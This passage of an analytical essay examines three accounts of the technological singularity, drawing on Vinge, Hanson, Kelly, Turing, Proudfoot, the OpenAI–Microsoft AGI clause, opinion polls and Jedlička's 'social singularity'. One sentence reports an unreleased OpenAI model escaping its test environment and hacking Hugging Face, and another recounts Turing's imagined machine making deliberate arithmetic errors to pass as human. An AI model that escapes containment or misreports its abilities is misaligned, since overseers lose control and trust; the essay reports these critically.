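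Bostrom asked whether unpredictability was part of the definition of the singularity. If superintelligence arrived suddenly and people could still predict a good deal about what followed, would there have been no singularity, or would Vinge have been wrong about what it was like? Bostrom also thought the strong claim would leave people with no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they couldn't anticipate the effects of their actions. He predicted that a superintelligence would probably colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought its values would probably be those of its makers, unless they made a serious mistake, and that anyone who knew those values would know roughly where the world was heading.

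Vinge agreed with Bostrom that the singularity was only one possible scenario and called its suddenness a plausible side effect of superintelligence. But he told the writer Damien Broderick that he had wanted the word partly to convey a "prediction horizon".

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that prediction doesn't require certainty. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody knew for sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people could reasonably think it very likely. Forecasters can also rule things out. Relativity gives strong reason to think that no machine, however clever, will send signals faster than light. In 1982 physicists used principles known since the 1920s to prove that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. People can therefore discover limits on future technology without knowing what that technology will be. Nielsen was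 less sure that anyone could say much about future politics or economics.

Vinge thought Nielsen's examples showed that some goals would stay out of reach even after the singularity. He recalled having suggested earlier, in his own voice or a character's, that any goal people could state and objectively measure might then be attainable.

Hanson disputed Vinge's comparison of people with goldfish. He argued that goldfish don't understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people can think abstractly and already know a lot about minds in general. People could therefore understand much about minds more capable than their own, and groups could manage what was too complex for any one person. Hanson thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a sharp horizon. He asked Vinge to disown the idea of an opaque wall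 because it had stopped clever people from thinking past it.

Vinge had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he had come to find views like Hanson's more plausible. Perhaps the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person's, but would draw on extraordinarily good intuition. He added that if the transition was gradual, speculating about superhuman minds would be a matter of life and death.

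Vinge was willing to defend a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He made a similar claim in his notes for a *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, where he described what comes beyond as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". Hanson complained on the mailing list that Vinge now seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That is a little unfair, because Vinge was also describing how these changes would differ from earlier ones. But "less understandable" is a matter of degree and doesn't give the singularity a date. The date has to come from the creation of superhuman minds, so the milder foresight account depends on the capability account for its threshold.

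### Three kinds of ignorance

Much of the exchange becomes clearer if one separates three claims:

- People can predict nothing about the world after the singularity.
- People cannot predict its details.
- People could not understand the outcome even after seeing it.

The claim that people can predict nothing is false if Nielsen's physical limits hold, and Vinge conceded as much.

The claim about details is probably true but weak. A poor chess player can't predict the moves of a much stronger one, since anyone who could would play just as well. The poor player can still predict who will win. Forecasters also routinely get the details of ordinary history wrong, so their failure marks a singularity only if it becomes much worse than usual.

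Understanding is separate from prediction. Meteorologists can explain a storm they couldn't have forecast a month earlier, and a dog may expect its owner home at six without understanding what a job is. So people might fail to predict what superhuman minds do but still understand it afterwards, as mathematicians can check a proof they would never have found.

Damien Sullivan, another of the commentators, thought that people could in principle follow anything a greater mind came up with, given time and data, because human thought is general in the way a computer is. A greater mind would be like a computer with more memory. In practice, though, a person checking one step a second would need about 32 million years to read a proof of 10^15 steps. A million people could share the work and finish in 32 years, which supports Hanson's point about groups, but none of them would have grasped the whole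 proof. People could therefore find some superhuman achievements impossible to follow in practice and others easy, with no single date at which understanding stops.

### A horizon that moves with the observer

The foresight account lies between the capability and recognition accounts because it holds that a technical change causes the singularity, but that when it occurs depends on whose foresight is considered. Similarly, the distance to the horizon at sea depends on the observer's height. Someone standing on a beach sees about 5 kilometres out, and a lookout 30 metres up a mast sees about 20. Geometry determines both distances regardless of what the two people believe, but there is no single horizon for all observers. The black hole is a misleading comparison here because its event horizon is in the same place for everyone outside.

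Alexander Chislenko, who also commented in 1998, preferred "concept horizon" because the term implies an observer. He thought that most people had already passed the singularity, since they had no useful model of where civilisation was going and would find the future about equally confusing whatever happened. Vinge's reply to him addressed a different point, the importance of trends in computer hardware. But Chislenko's remark shows that the account is incomplete until it specifies whose foresight counts. Ordinary citizens could lose track of where civilisation is going decades before the best-informed experts do.

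Enhanced people or machines might never reach a singularity of their own. In a message that den Otter (1998) quoted on the mailing list, Michael Lorrey argued that the singularity "is ALWAYS in the future" because approaching it would amplify people's intelligence, so they would see further and the horizon would recede.

Solomonoff's loop, in which each round of improvement takes half as long as the one before, makes this more precise. Suppose a machine can always foresee the results of the next two rounds, which at first take three years. After ten rounds, the next two take about a day, so the machine can see only a day ahead. But it also thinks 1,024 times as fast, so it can do as much thinking in that day as it originally did in three years, and it would notice no loss of foresight. A person who could foresee the same two rounds but hadn't sped up would have a day to prepare for changes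 instead of three years. Lorrey is therefore right only about those who keep pace with the machine.

### Why an exponential curve always looks steep ahead

The technology writer Kevin Kelly reached a similar conclusion from the shape of growth curves in his essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, written for The Technium in 2006. He began with a chart from Kurzweil's 2005 book that shows the gaps between major events in evolution and technology shrinking towards the present. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended the chart for Washington Monthly and found that the singularity seemed due immediately rather than in forty years. Kelly added that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

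Kurzweil objected that nobody can validly extend a chart like this one, with logarithmic scales on both axes. He was right, because the chart measures time backwards from whenever someone draws it, so the line always points to the present. That is a good reason to distrust any date taken from the chart, but it doesn't show that there will be no singularity.

Kelly's more general argument is about exponential growth, which looks the same from every point on the curve. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year:

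| Year | Ten years earlier | That year | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| 20 | 1,024 | about 1 million | about 1.1 billion |
| 30 | about 1 million | about 1.1 billion | about 1.1 trillion |

In every row, the quantity has grown 1,024-fold in the past ten years and will do so again in the next ten. Observers who each set their own year's level to 1 will draw identical graphs, nearly flat before that year and nearly vertical after it, because 2^(t + s) = 2^t × 2^s. Moving t years along the curve only changes the units, so there is no particular point where growth takes off.

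The argument fails for growth with a true finite-time singularity. If a quantity grows as 1/(T − t), the time left before T equals the length of the doubling that has just finished. People whose last doubling took 32 years have 32 years left, and people whose last doubling took six months have six months left. The two groups see different graphs, and each can calculate T from its own graph as long as the formula holds.

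A quantity that grows exponentially can cross a threshold that doesn't show in the shape of its curve. Water heated by one degree a minute boils at 100 degrees, an unremarkable point on its temperature graph. Kurzweil's *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006) gives the internet as an example. When its predecessor, the Arpanet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 80 million was also three doublings and looked the same on a logarithmic plot, but it changed the world. When Kelly republished his essay in early 2026, a reader objected that a phase transition is a change in the rules, which can be abrupt even if the underlying quantity changes smoothly. Kelly agreed, admitted that he had conflated the two ideas, and said that a phase transition could come "any day now".

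Kelly's original argument is still a problem for the foresight account. If people can foresee the effects of only three doublings, and each doubling takes two years, their horizon is always six years away, so they never reach it. To give the singularity a date, the account's supporters must assume either that doubling times get shorter or that there is a threshold, such as the arrival of minds smarter than the forecasters.

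The neuroscientist Anil Seth made the point about steepness again in 2026, in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. Seth said that everyone on an exponential curve sees a steep rise ahead, so feeling that you are at a critical point is very bad evidence that you are. This is a sound objection to relying on the feeling. But Seth also concluded that people could identify the singularity only in hindsight. That doesn't follow from the shape of the curve, because if an exponential has no special point, people won't find one by looking back either.

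Hindsight helps only if something besides the rate of growth has changed. Kelly argued for this separately by imagining cavemen round a fire, one of whom announces that they are *talking*, while the others have no idea what he means. On this view, people can't recognise a new level of organisation until they have the concepts that come with it. That may be true of language, but it is less clearly true of superintelligence, which people had been describing for decades before anyone tried to build it.

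### Altman's "gentle" singularity

Altman opened *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, with the claim that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". Most of what follows is much calmer, and he expected people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. The singularity "happens bit by bit", he wrote, as wonders become routine. People who are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel. Progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve".

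Whether both claims can be true depends on what the event horizon stands for. In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) took it to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. He gave the example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding program that rewrote its own code over 80 generations and raised its score on a standard coding test from 20 to 50 per cent. On this reading the claims are compatible, because a self-improvement loop can start slowly. They are also compatible if Altman meant a point of no return, which, by Bostrom's comparison, people could cross without noticing.

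The two claims are much harder to reconcile on the foresight account. Altman forecast that systems able to work out novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. The first forecast was right, since AI models solved several open mathematical problems in 2026. He also wrote that most of the path ahead "is now lit", which he couldn't have justified if he had lost the ability to see ahead. He did find it hard to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035, which suggests the horizon was still about ten years ahead of him.

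People can only be past someone else's horizon in this sense. Altman came close to saying so when he asked readers to think back to 2020 and how the AI of 2025 would have sounded then. By that standard he was past the horizon of 2020, but people in most periods of rapid change have been past the horizon of a few years earlier. Vinge met the same difficulty with a gentle version of his singularity, in which humanity and its machines gradually become a kind of superorganism. He recalled that someone in the audience at a 1982 AI conference thought this had happened centuries ago.

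The smooth curve is also weak support for the word "gentle". An exponential curve is smooth whether a savings account or an infection is doubling, so its smoothness doesn't show whether the outcome will be good. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, complained in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to convince people everything would be fine, when by default it would not be.

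## The singularity as a judgement that machines have surpassed people

On the recognition account, the singularity comes when people judge that machines have surpassed them. It therefore depends on what people think, whereas on the foresight account it depends on what they can foresee. Few writers have defended the recognition account as a definition of the singularity. The best arguments for it come from an older debate about whether machines can be intelligent, especially from the mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing.

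### Turing on the observer

Turing's 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, "Intelligent Machinery", ends with a section called "Intelligence as an emotional concept". He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. People who can explain and predict what a machine does feel little temptation to call it intelligent. Two people could therefore watch the same machine and disagree about whether it is intelligent, because one of them had worked out its rules.

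The philosopher Diane Proudfoot bases an interpretation of Turing on this passage. *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications* (Proudfoot, 2020) also describes the experiment that came with it. Programmable computers were hardly available, so a person with pencil, paper and a set of rules played the part of the machine. A weak chess player sat in one room and played against either this "paper machine" or another weak player in a second room. Turing had tried something similar and reported that the player might find it quite difficult to tell the two opponents apart.

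In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed a test based on conversation instead of chess. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and tries to identify the machine. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of succeeding after five minutes. He also forecast that by the end of the century "general educated opinion will have altered so much" that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction.

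Turing didn't write that a change of opinion would *make* machines think, although his forecast about opinion resembles the recognition account. Earlier in the same paper he considered settling the question "Can machines think?" with a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. He wanted the observer to matter, but not for majority opinion to decide the question.

### Concepts that depend on a response

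Proudfoot's explanation is that Turing treated intelligence as a response-dependent concept, one that applies to a thing because suitable judges would respond to it in a certain way. Colour is the usual example. On this view, a tomato is red if and only if it would look red to people with normal sight in normal light. The general form is:

A thing is C if and only if suitable judges, in suitable conditions, would judge it to be C.

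The formula depends on which judges and conditions count as suitable. A tomato that looks brown under a yellow street lamp still counts as red, because street lighting is a poor condition for judging colour. If "suitable" just meant "likely to get the right answer", the formula would be empty.

Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, finds both a condition and a judge in Turing's imitation game. The condition is a conversation on almost any subject with a person and a machine, both hidden from view. The judge is an average interrogator, not an expert on machines. Turing allowed that a thinking machine might fail the test, so passing is enough to show thinking but isn't required for it. Proudfoot therefore states the criterion with "if" rather than "if and only if": a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator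 in an unrestricted game. The words "in the actual world" exclude a machine that stores a reply to every possible conversation, because nobody could build one.

Most commentators read the game differently. Many think Turing was a behaviourist, who held that a machine thinks if it behaves as though it does. Others think he took success in the game as evidence of inner processes like a person's. Proudfoot objects that the game would be an oddly indirect test of behaviour. Someone interested only in behaviour could give the machine problems to solve, with no human rival and no deception. Turing's scoring instead counts the interrogator's mistakes.

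The philosopher Peter Millican reads the word "emotional" as a warning that people's judgements of intelligence are prejudiced and that they should guard against this. On that reading, the 1948 passage counts against the recognition account. Proudfoot replies that Turing used a different phrase, "purely emotional", for objections he thought argument could not address. Immediately after the passage, Turing also described an experiment that depends on the observer's response, which would be odd if he wanted to exclude such responses. Proudfoot has the stronger argument. Even so, Turing could have been wrong about intelligence, and his beliefs do not establish anything about the singularity.

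### From "would judge" to "do judge"

Under this formula, machines have surpassed people if and only if suitable judges, in suitable conditions, would judge that they have. Nobody has to have actually made this judgement. A tomato in a closed refrigerator is red even though nobody is looking at it. Similarly, machines in a secret laboratory could already have surpassed people, provided that suitable judges would say so after testing them. The singularity could therefore happen without anyone noticing, as it could on the capability account.

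To make the date depend on recognition, a defender has to replace "would judge" with "do judge", and neither Turing nor Proudfoot provides an argument for that. The choice of judges matters too:

| Who decides | When the singularity happens | Could the public miss it? | Could the public be wrong about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | When most people think machines have surpassed them | No | No, because the majority is right by definition |
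| An appointed panel | When the panel reaches its verdict | Yes | Yes, but the panel could not |
| Idealised judges | When such judges would reach that verdict if they tested the machines | Yes | Yes, and so could any real panel |

The Lifeboat Foundation's unsigned post *The Singularity is So Yesterday* suggests that the singularity may already have passed unnoticed because people ask AI superficial questions and get superficial answers. This is a contradiction if the public decides whether machines have surpassed people, but it makes sense if idealised judges decide, because superficial questions are poor conditions for judging intelligence, much as street lighting is for judging colour. However, the post offers little evidence that better questions would change the verdict.

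The imitation game also cannot show that a machine has *surpassed* people. A machine wins by passing for a person, so it has to hide whatever it does better. In Turing's sample dialogue, the machine takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and then answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing later explains that a machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic because its accuracy would give it away. To judge whether a machine has surpassed them, people need to see its best performance and have a way to score answers that are better than their own.

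### Handing over decisions

The strongest argument for counting people's actual judgements is that people hand decisions to machines only once they judge the machines to be better, so the social consequences follow the judgement rather than the capability. Suppose that a diagnostic system becomes more accurate than a hospital's doctors in January, and a trial convinces the hospital of this in June. The doctors go on making the diagnoses until June, and changes in their jobs, training and legal liability date from then too. The same changes would begin in June even if the trial was flawed and the system was never any better.

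That is roughly right about the hospital, but "only" is too strong. A company may prefer a machine it knows is worse than its staff if the machine costs a hundredth as much. Machines can also do things that nobody assigned to them. Live Science reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment in 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blamed incompetent security and saw no sign of superintelligence. Either way, the consequences didn't depend on anyone judging the model to be better than people at anything.

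Even if a judgement causes the consequences, it doesn't follow that the judgement is the event. A fire alarm empties a building whether or not there is a fire, so the time it rang explains when people left, but the alarm is still not the fire. Changes that expectation alone can produce belong to the social singularity, and a defender of the recognition account needs a further reason to say that machines have also surpassed people.

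### A definition that requires visibility

*The Advent of Technological Singularity* (Lara, Lizcano and colleagues, 2019) comes close to including an observer in its definition of the singularity. It sets three conditions: someone must achieve AGI, which the paper uses to mean AI that surpasses human intelligence, and the AGI must then be replicated and become visible.

They expect the last two conditions to be met without special effort. Von Neumann showed in the 1940s how a machine could copy itself, and they think nobody could keep an AGI secret, since a secret shared by three people is no longer a secret. Visibility therefore adds hardly any delay in their account, but it is not enough for recognition, because everyone can see a machine and still disagree about whether it has surpassed them.

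The paper is better known for its estimate of an 83 per cent probability that AGI will come about. Lara and colleagues listed nine abilities, including learning, creativity, reasoning and taking the initiative. They then estimated how strongly seven achievements supported each one, from the victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world chess champion Garry Kasparov to the program AlphaZero, which taught itself the board game Go. They used Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to turn these estimates into a score for each ability. Six scores were above 92 per cent, one was 60 per cent and two were 50 per cent, the value for an ability with no evidence either way.

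The 83 per cent is the average of the nine scores, which is the wrong calculation if AGI needs all nine abilities. The probability of having them all can't be higher than the probability of the least likely one, which is 50 per cent. If the abilities are independent, it is the product of the nine scores, about 14 per cent. The calculation also leaves out replication and visibility. Lara and colleagues present the result as an objective metric, unlike the mere opinions of earlier writers, but it is also a judgement because they chose the probabilities that went into it.

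### "I know it when I see it"

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released a model called o3, and the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), "I think it is AGI, seriously." He told readers to ask the model lots of questions and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, and borrowed "I know it when I see it" from the American judge Potter Stewart, who had written it about pornography.

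This differs from the recognition account, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone who *knows* a thing on seeing it claims to detect something that is already there. Cowen's follow-up post, which New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025) quotes, makes this plainer. He wrote that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans, pretty much across the board", and that it was time to admit it, which implies that it was already true. Cowen was making a claim about capability and offering his own impression as the evidence.

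Others considered the same model and weren't persuaded. Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, called the argument "half-assed". AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* conceded that people could reasonably call the model AGI, but held that doing so "says more about AGI than o3". The essay argues that no particular level of capability has special significance, so there is no threshold to recognize. A defender of the recognition account could accept that and reply that people create the threshold by agreeing on one, although they had not agreed in April 2025.

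Cowen's post also counts against the practical argument. He said that AGI is "not much of a social event" because people would take a long time to learn to use it properly, and he didn't expect share prices to move much. If he was right, people could recognise that a machine had matched them and then carry on much as before.

AGI only has to match people, whereas the recognition account of the singularity requires a judgement that machines have surpassed them. Declaring AGI is therefore not the same as declaring the singularity. Someone could agree with everything in Cowen's first post and still think the singularity was decades away.

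### The contract that turned on a declaration

For several years, a judgement that OpenAI had achieved AGI would have had legal force. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. That phrase implied a condition that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows what happened to this condition.

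The companies therefore needed to know what would count as AGI. OpenAI's charter defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves much room for argument about "most" and "outperform". In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This financial test still required judgement, because somebody would have had to decide whether the systems were able to earn that much before the money came in.

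At first, OpenAI's own declaration of AGI was the trigger. That left the decision to the company with the most to gain from a declaration, while Microsoft had strong reasons to oppose one. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration, as OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. The new agreement also reduced the consequences of a declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if AGI came first. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would continue sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

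Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) asked how the experts would decide. They never had to, because in April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that the revenue payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. Willison took this to mean that the clause no longer applied.

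While it was in force, the clause was the closest practical example of the recognition account. Microsoft's rights would not have ended, however capable OpenAI's systems became, until the right people had made a judgement about those systems. But the companies wrote that the panel would *verify* AGI, and a panel can verify only something that is already true or false. Its verdict would have settled what the companies owed each other, even if it was wrong about whether OpenAI's systems outperformed people at most economically valuable work.

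### Renaming without judging

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's guide to the order, explains that for now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. The order doesn't change any statute or impose any duty on companies. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new federal definition, but only Congress can enact one.

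The White House presented the change from "AI" to "super intelligence" partly as a recognition of what the technology could do. The new name "conveys the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today", according to a fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. Trump also complained that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He had polled his Truth Social followers on the name, but not on whether machines had surpassed people. Of more than 50,000 voters, 65 per cent preferred "super intelligence" to "superior intelligence", according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*.

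The order covers every system that meets the legal definition of AI, however modest. A program that predicts which tax returns contain mistakes is now officially Super Intelligence, and the label doesn't require any comparison with a person. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the word typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Giella found in December that some agencies were still saying "AI".

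Turing forecast that "the use of words" and educated opinion would change together, as if one would bring about the other. The order changed the official word overnight but didn't change opinion. Under OpenAI's clause, by contrast, the word "AGI" stayed the same, and the clause's effect depended on whether the right people would apply it. A defender of the recognition account therefore can't date the singularity from a change in vocabulary, because people have to use the words to express a comparison they have actually made.

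### What people say when pollsters ask them

In July 2026 YouGov ran a poll much like the one Turing called absurd, asking 1,110 American adults whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* reports that 33 per cent answered better, 29 per cent worse and 25 per cent about the same. The margin of error was about 4 points, so the public was roughly evenly split.

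| AI compared with people on | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking, against the average person | 33% | 29% |
| Thinking, against the average college professor | 30% | 29% |
| Questions that require factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Questions that require complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Questions that require creativity | 25% | 37% |

If the singularity requires a majority to say that AI thinks better than the average person, it hadn't happened by July 2026, although 58 per cent said that AI thinks better or about the same. The average person is also a low standard for surpassing humanity, since half of all people may do better. The poll's highest standard was the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the only one of 14 individuals whom more people rated above AI than below it. The other 13 included "you", and more respondents rated AI above themselves at thinking than below.

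Some of the answers reflect people's opinions of each other more than their opinions of machines. AI led the average person by 4 points, but when the pollster mentioned a party, it led Democrats by 13 and Republicans by 15, because supporters of each party took a low view of the other side's intelligence. Small majorities also put AI above Donald Trump (52 per cent) and Joe Biden (51 per cent).

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) compares how Americans rated AI against people on particular tasks in 2023 and 2026. On every task included in both surveys, more Americans thought AI did worse than people than thought it did better. The gap narrowed, with the share who thought AI was worse falling by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. But most of those who changed their minds moved to "about the same". The share answering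 "better" rose only for helping students with homework, from 26 to 29 per cent.

Americans were evenly divided about whether AI thinks better than people, but mostly doubted that it does particular jobs better. The two polls used different questions and different samples, which may explain part of the difference. "Thinking" may also remind people of answering questions, where they rate AI highly, while driving and medicine remind them of what happens when it makes a mistake. Proponents of the recognition account need to specify which of these judgements matters. The practical argument favours Gallup's questions, because hospitals and passengers hand over particular tasks rather than thinking in general.

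YouGov also found that heavy AI users were more likely to rate it above people. The poll doesn't show whether they use AI because they think it is better, as the practical argument implies, or think it is better because they have used it.

### Gullible judges

Seth told Live Science that the Turing test "is a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence". Seth said it measures what it would take for a person to decide that an AI is intelligent, and that the answer keeps changing. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* similarly says the test perhaps shows whether people are willing to accept a machine as intelligent, but does not treat this as a fault.

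Proudfoot answers that Turing designed the game so that gullibility would not affect the result. The interrogator questions a person and a machine side by side, so a tendency to see minds everywhere should help both equally. In the early years of the Loebner contest, an annual chatbot competition, interrogators were so anxious not to be fooled that they would rather mistake a person for a machine than the reverse. Turing had already worried in 1952, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, that a jury questioning one hidden player at a time might answer "machine" every time without thinking properly.

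These precautions are a good defence of the game against Seth's objection, but they apply only within it. Cowen had no hidden human to compare with o3, and YouGov's respondents answered from memory and reputation. The objection is therefore serious if the public decides when the singularity happens, but much less so if a carefully designed panel does.

### Standards that rise after each success

If people raise their standards whenever a machine meets them, they may never judge that machines have surpassed them, whatever the machines can do. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter provided the classic example in 1996, when Deep Blue played its first match against Kasparov. He said he had believed that chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. According to Scientific American, Hofstadter also explained the habit, saying that to keep humanity distinct, people downgrade each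 ability that machines acquire.

Turing noticed that people who learn how a machine does something tend to find its method "really rather base". He also thought that the wish to believe in human superiority was probably strongest among intellectuals, because they value the power of thinking more than others do. If he was right, a panel of experts may be biased against concluding that machines have surpassed people.

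Scientific American reports that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, decisively passed the Turing test in 2025 and that this barely made the news. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, however, maintains that no reported test has met Turing's conditions. If the magazine is right, Turing's forecast about the imitation game came true about 25 years late, and people still disagree about whether machines think.

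Raising the standard is sometimes justified. Before Deep Blue, people could reasonably believe that only a generally intelligent mind would play chess that well. Deep Blue was evidence that they were wrong, and changing their minds was the right response.

The problem is also smaller for the recognition account than it first appears. People can keep redefining "intelligent" to exclude whatever machines have just done, but it is much harder to redefine "better than us" once a machine has won. Hofstadter, for example, changed his mind about whether chess requires thought, but he didn't deny that a computer could beat him at it. People can still move the comparison to another activity, from chess to Go and from Go to writing novels, and they could keep doing so for as long as there is anything they do better than machines.

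A defender of the recognition account might try to stop the threshold from moving by choosing judges from a particular year, but the account gives no reason to prefer 1995 to 1950 or 2026, and judges from each year could date the singularity differently. A friend of the Scientific American writer suggested that people from 1995 would consider today's AI humanlike and perhaps superhuman. If so, the singularity may have happened by the standards of 1995, even though YouGov's respondents were still divided in 2026.

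### When everybody is wrong

Public judgement alone cannot make the singularity happen, because the public can be deceived. A company could secretly employ thousands of experts to write the answers that its "AI" gives, and the answers could be so good that within a year almost everyone agreed that machines had surpassed people. If public judgement were enough, the singularity would then have happened, even though no machine involved could do anything remarkable. But people who discovered the fraud would say that they had been mistaken, not that the singularity had been real until the fraud was exposed. This example leaves open whether withdrawing a *sound* judgement could undo the transition.

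If the singularity is defined as the point at which a majority of people think machines have surpassed them, it can occur without any change in the machines. Suppose 49.9 per cent of people think so on Monday and 50.1 per cent on Tuesday. The definition places the singularity on Tuesday, even if opinion shifted only because a few people read a persuasive article.

Idealised judges avoid both problems, because they would have inspected the company's offices and wouldn't be swayed by an article. Proudfoot defends Turing's criterion along these lines against Shlomo Danziger, who reads Turing as holding that a machine is intelligent if society perceives it as such. Proudfoot argues that a judgement can depend on human responses and still be objective, meaning free from personal bias, if the judges and conditions are suitable. But the more the judges know, and the better their methods, the more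 they resemble instruments for detecting a fact about capability. Perfect judges would always be right, so the singularity would have the same date on the recognition and capability accounts.

### Which comes first

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The same question applies to every response-dependent concept. For the singularity, the question is whether people judge that machines have surpassed them because machines have done so, or whether that judgement is what makes it true.

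People judge that the computer is better at chess because it wins, and it would go on winning if they all denied it. Similarly, a mathematical proof is valid or invalid before anyone reads it. For other abilities, Socrates's second option is more plausible. One comedian is funnier than another because audiences of the right kind laugh more, and it is hard to see what else being funnier could consist of. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks that AI should do as well as the best human experts before it counts as AGI, and Live Science mentions one of each kind. One is to write legal briefs without inventing any cases, which a clerk can check in a law library. The other is to write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, which can be tested only by what suitable judges think of them.

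The recognition account is therefore partly true. How much of it is true depends on how much of human ability is like comedy, where success depends on how people respond, rather than chess, where it doesn't. But even in comedy, a joke is funny if the right audience would laugh at it, so a machine's play could be the funniest in history before anyone had read it.

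## The singularity as a social upheaval caused by expectation

Defining the singularity as a social upheaval avoids the problem that the recognition account faces when everybody is wrong, because the upheaval is just as real if the expectation that caused it is false. In the case of the company whose secret staff of experts wrote its AI's answers, exposing the fraud would show that its machines had never surpassed anyone, but it wouldn't bring back the jobs that other firms had cut in the meantime.

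### Beliefs with real consequences

The American sociologist W. I. Thomas stated the underlying idea: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, called this the Thomas theorem and illustrated it with the Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932 until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. No bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors more reason to withdraw their money too. Within two days the bank really is insolvent. The bank was fictitious, as *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) notes, but Merton meant it to explain what had happened to hundreds of real banks.

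Merton contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit doesn't change when astronomers predict its return. Similarly, believing that an AI model has surpassed people doesn't make that model more capable. But the belief can lead investors to pay for the chips and researchers that produce a better model, and it can lead employers and voters to act before a better model exists.

The Thomas theorem is a weaker claim than Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a false belief becomes true. Thomas claimed only that a belief has real effects, which is enough for a social singularity. If half the employers in a country wrongly thought AI could replace their staff and dismissed them, there would be an upheaval, even though AI still could not do the work.

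### Jedlička's two singularities

The distinction between a technological and a social singularity comes from Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a paper from the Czech Academy of Sciences. The paper criticises forecasts of gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over the economy, culture and government to AI bit by bit until they can't take them back. Jedlička thinks these forecasts portray society as too passive. In them, feedback loops only make things worse, and hardly anyone organises to stop the process.

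Jedlička defines the technological singularity as a technical threshold, such as AGI or an intelligence explosion, and the social singularity as a break in society caused by the expectation that this threshold is approaching. People start to act as though the threshold were already arriving or could not be stopped. Their response must be strong enough to redirect how people develop, deploy or govern AI, so protest and slow regulation don't qualify by themselves. The social singularity can therefore happen first, and it can speed up, delay or prevent the technological one.

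The definition has two weak points. Jedlička doesn't specify how much redirection is enough, so two people could agree about every protest and law and still disagree about whether a social singularity had occurred. He also later makes the term much broader by applying it to responses to the "anticipated or actual emergence" of the technology. If AI really replaced most accountants and they rioted, the technology would have caused the upheaval in the ordinary way. Only the narrower version, in which expectation causes the upheaval, adds anything to the older accounts.

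### How expectation could produce a break

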